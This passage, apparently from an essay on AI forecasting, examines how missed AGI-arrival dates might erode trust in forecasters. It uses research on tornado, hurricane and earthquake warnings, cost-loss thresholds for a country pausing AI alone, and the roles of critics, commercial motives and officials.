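People may never agree on whether AGI has arrived. Trust affected people's impressions of tornado warnings even though those have a clear official record, and it can have more influence when the event has no agreed definition. When a date passes, people who trusted the forecaster can say the prediction was nearly right, and those who didn't can call it a failure.

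Honest forecasters who name a date can end up looking worse than vague ones, because a warning with no timetable can't be proved wrong. One commenter on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* suggested that such predictions are the safest to make. Another replied that listeners start out regarding a vague predictor as useless and never have a reason to change their minds. The reply is right about careful listeners, because a prediction that fits every outcome can't earn their trust.

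A missed date for AGI may look like a close call if AI has made enough progress by then. If AI has automated most programming by the end of 2027 but can't yet do everything else, many people will think the forecasters were off by a year or two rather than wrong, so they should lose less trust in them.

Each powerful new model that kills nobody resembles a hurricane that doesn't flood the house. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen take more risks afterwards. A much stronger AI that causes no catastrophe could therefore raise trust in people who predict AGI and lower it in people who predict extinction. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from written scenarios.

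### Who acts and who pays

A household that evacuates bears the burden and gets the benefit, but warnings about AGI are mostly meant to get governments and companies to act, and other people bear the burden of those actions. Another commenter on *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* uses the fable to illustrate the problem. For the shepherd, a wolf is a hundred times as bad as giving a warning, but for the neighbours it is only ten times as bad as responding to one. If there are twenty false alarms for every wolf, the chance that a warning is real is about 5%. The shepherd should keep shouting, because that is above his threshold of 1%, and the neighbours should stay at home, because it is below their threshold of 10%. Rigos and colleagues found the same conflict between an authority and an evacuee.

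A government needs a higher probability of catastrophe to justify pausing AI development if it would be pausing alone. Suppose that a pause would do a country 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do it 100. If every country paused and the danger disappeared, a pause would be worthwhile above a 1% chance of catastrophe. If one country's pause removed only a tenth of the danger, it would prevent 10 units of harm instead of 100, and the threshold would rise to 10%.

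Lost trust can then decide whether pausing alone is justified. After one missed 50% forecast, the listener in the earlier example should think the next 50% forecast has about a 21% chance of coming true. Somebody who heard only the date, and whose trust fell to 10%, should put the chance at about 9%, which is more than enough to justify a joint pause but slightly too little to justify pausing alone. These figures also partly support people who would warn anyway, because even the less trusting listener should accept modest precautions, such as outside testing and accident reporting.

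Without some limit, however, this argument would justify acting on the word of a forecaster who is nearly always wrong, as long as the claimed harm is big enough, and anyone can claim an enormous harm. The 9% also depends on the assumption that an alarmist's events happen 5% of the time. If they never happen, the figure is 4.5%.

Governments that believe a warning about AI can also prevent what it predicts, whereas evacuating a town doesn't change a hurricane's path. If they do, less informed people may conclude that the warning was false. The millennium bug is a familiar example. Programmers spent years correcting old software, few systems failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the fuss had been unnecessary.

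The same point gives forecasters an excuse for any missed date. *Consider chilling out in 2028* noted that if the *AI 2027* scenario doesn't come true, its supporters could say that its publicity changed the outcome. They would need evidence for that claim, such as a law or an agreement between companies that visibly slowed development. Lifland and colleagues made such claims easier to judge by stating in advance that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows down.

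### Many speakers and their critics

Americans get tornado warnings from one agency, but they hear AGI predictions from company founders, researchers, campaigners and journalists, and may trust all of them less when one is wrong. Suppose ten people each name a different year from 2026 to 2035, and AGI arrives in 2035. The first nine people are each wrong only once, but a listener who treats all ten as one source hears nine false alarms in a row and will probably ignore the correct tenth prediction.

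Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the wish of many climate scientists to appear unanimous may make the danger seem more serious while undermining the scientists' credibility. Rode and Fischbeck's counts of failed forecasts can't test this idea.

Some of the people giving these warnings also sell AI. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, calls the warnings self-promotion disguised as self-criticism. Marcus also criticizes the companies, but he thinks many insiders sincerely believe what they say.

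The motive matters because people forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie. In the evacuation game of Rigos and colleagues, suspicion of the authority's interests was enough to make people ignore orders before any false alarm. AI companies' interests are harder to judge than those of an agency that just orders too many evacuations, because frightening claims can attract investors but also lead to regulation. Overall, commercial interests probably make a missed date more damaging, though the evidence for this is a mathematical model and some opinion pieces.

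Critics then publicize missed AI predictions, which rarely happens with tornado warnings. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists each prediction's author and deadline and explains what went wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) places AI warnings in a long line of failed prophecies of doom, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. A listener who accepts that comparison will count other people's failed predictions against AI forecasters who didn't make them.

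Good evidence shows that critics of a warning can change behaviour in a real emergency. Before Hurricane Irma hit Florida in September 2017, conservative commentators, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh, cast doubt on the forecasts. *Political Storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) estimated that 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. The gap hadn't existed in earlier hurricanes, and it remained among voters who lived within 150 metres of each other. The estimates use location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas, so they don't depend on people's memories.

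That eleven-point gap is nearly twice the six points that Huang's pooled correlation implies for people who had evacuated unnecessarily. The two estimates come from very different methods, but they suggest that a hostile commentator can do at least as much harm as a false alarm. Irma wasn't a false alarm, so avoiding missed dates wouldn't protect AI forecasters from this kind of loss.

Sceptics make bad predictions too. The Argument looked back at forecasts for 2025 and found that those driven by liking or hating AI had done badly. That summer, Marcus wrote that he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. AI has since resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Jones counts warnings as failures even though some, such as Hubinger's, have years left to run. If listeners scored both sides in the same way, a missed AGI date would damage the forecasters' credibility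 less relative to their opponents', but nobody has shown that listeners do this.

### An audience of officials

Nearly all of the surveys asked residents, but the people who can slow AI development are ministers, legislators and regulators. They can have staff read the forecast and find its stated probability, and they can question its author, as senators questioned Kokotajlo in September. This could help a forecaster, because volunteers who could check an alarm discounted it much less than those who couldn't.

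Officials also answer to voters and parties. *Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports interviews with Florida legislators and state health and emergency management officials. Several said that trust in public health agencies divided along party lines. One legislator, describing how the party in power affected this, asked "what federal agency am I supposed to trust on this stuff anymore?" The study didn't concern false alarms, and its interviewees were recalling a pandemic in one state, but it gives reason to doubt that officials judge a warning mainly on the forecaster's record.

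Officials may also suffer personally for a false alarm, as the county supervisors did at Mammoth Lakes. So an official who privately trusts an AGI forecaster may still do nothing after a public miss, because the miss has made action harder to defend. Dow found the reverse among hurricane evacuees, who may have trusted officials less but left anyway.

### Which findings carry over

The survey result that applies best to AGI is that people's impression of a forecaster's record can differ greatly from the record itself. Tornado and flood researchers found this in three separate populations, and the reasons for it are stronger with AGI, because the event is harder to define and the speakers are easier to confuse with one another. The finding that trust and response are separate also carries over well. It follows from the cost-loss rule and fits the hurricane evidence, so polls of trust in AI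 forecasters won't by themselves show how much governments will do.

The case for stating probabilities also applies to AGI forecasts, provided people see the probabilities. Stating them helped in the salting experiments and in the tests of experts' credibility, where everyone saw the number. It will help much less when a forecast reaches most people as a year in a headline.

The earthquake predictions resemble the AGI case more than siren warnings do, but they are still weak evidence about it. The best evidence of disillusionment is what people said, after a forecast that seismologists had rejected, about how they would respond. The near-miss experiments plausibly show how people might interpret AI progress without disaster, but not how many would interpret it that way. The steady evacuation rates in the Carolinas are only slightly reassuring, because residents there were protecting their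 own families from a storm they could watch on television, and many had seen earlier forecasts come true.

The tornado figures don't carry over to AGI predictions. Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated that tornado deaths are 12% to 29% higher where the false alarm ratio is one standard deviation higher. That estimate describes places with many warnings each, and AGI has no such ratio because it can arrive only once. The best warning thresholds in Roulston and Smith's model and the decline in sheltering during Ukraine's air raids don't carry over for the same reason. We can't use any of these numbers to predict what will happen on 1 January 2028.
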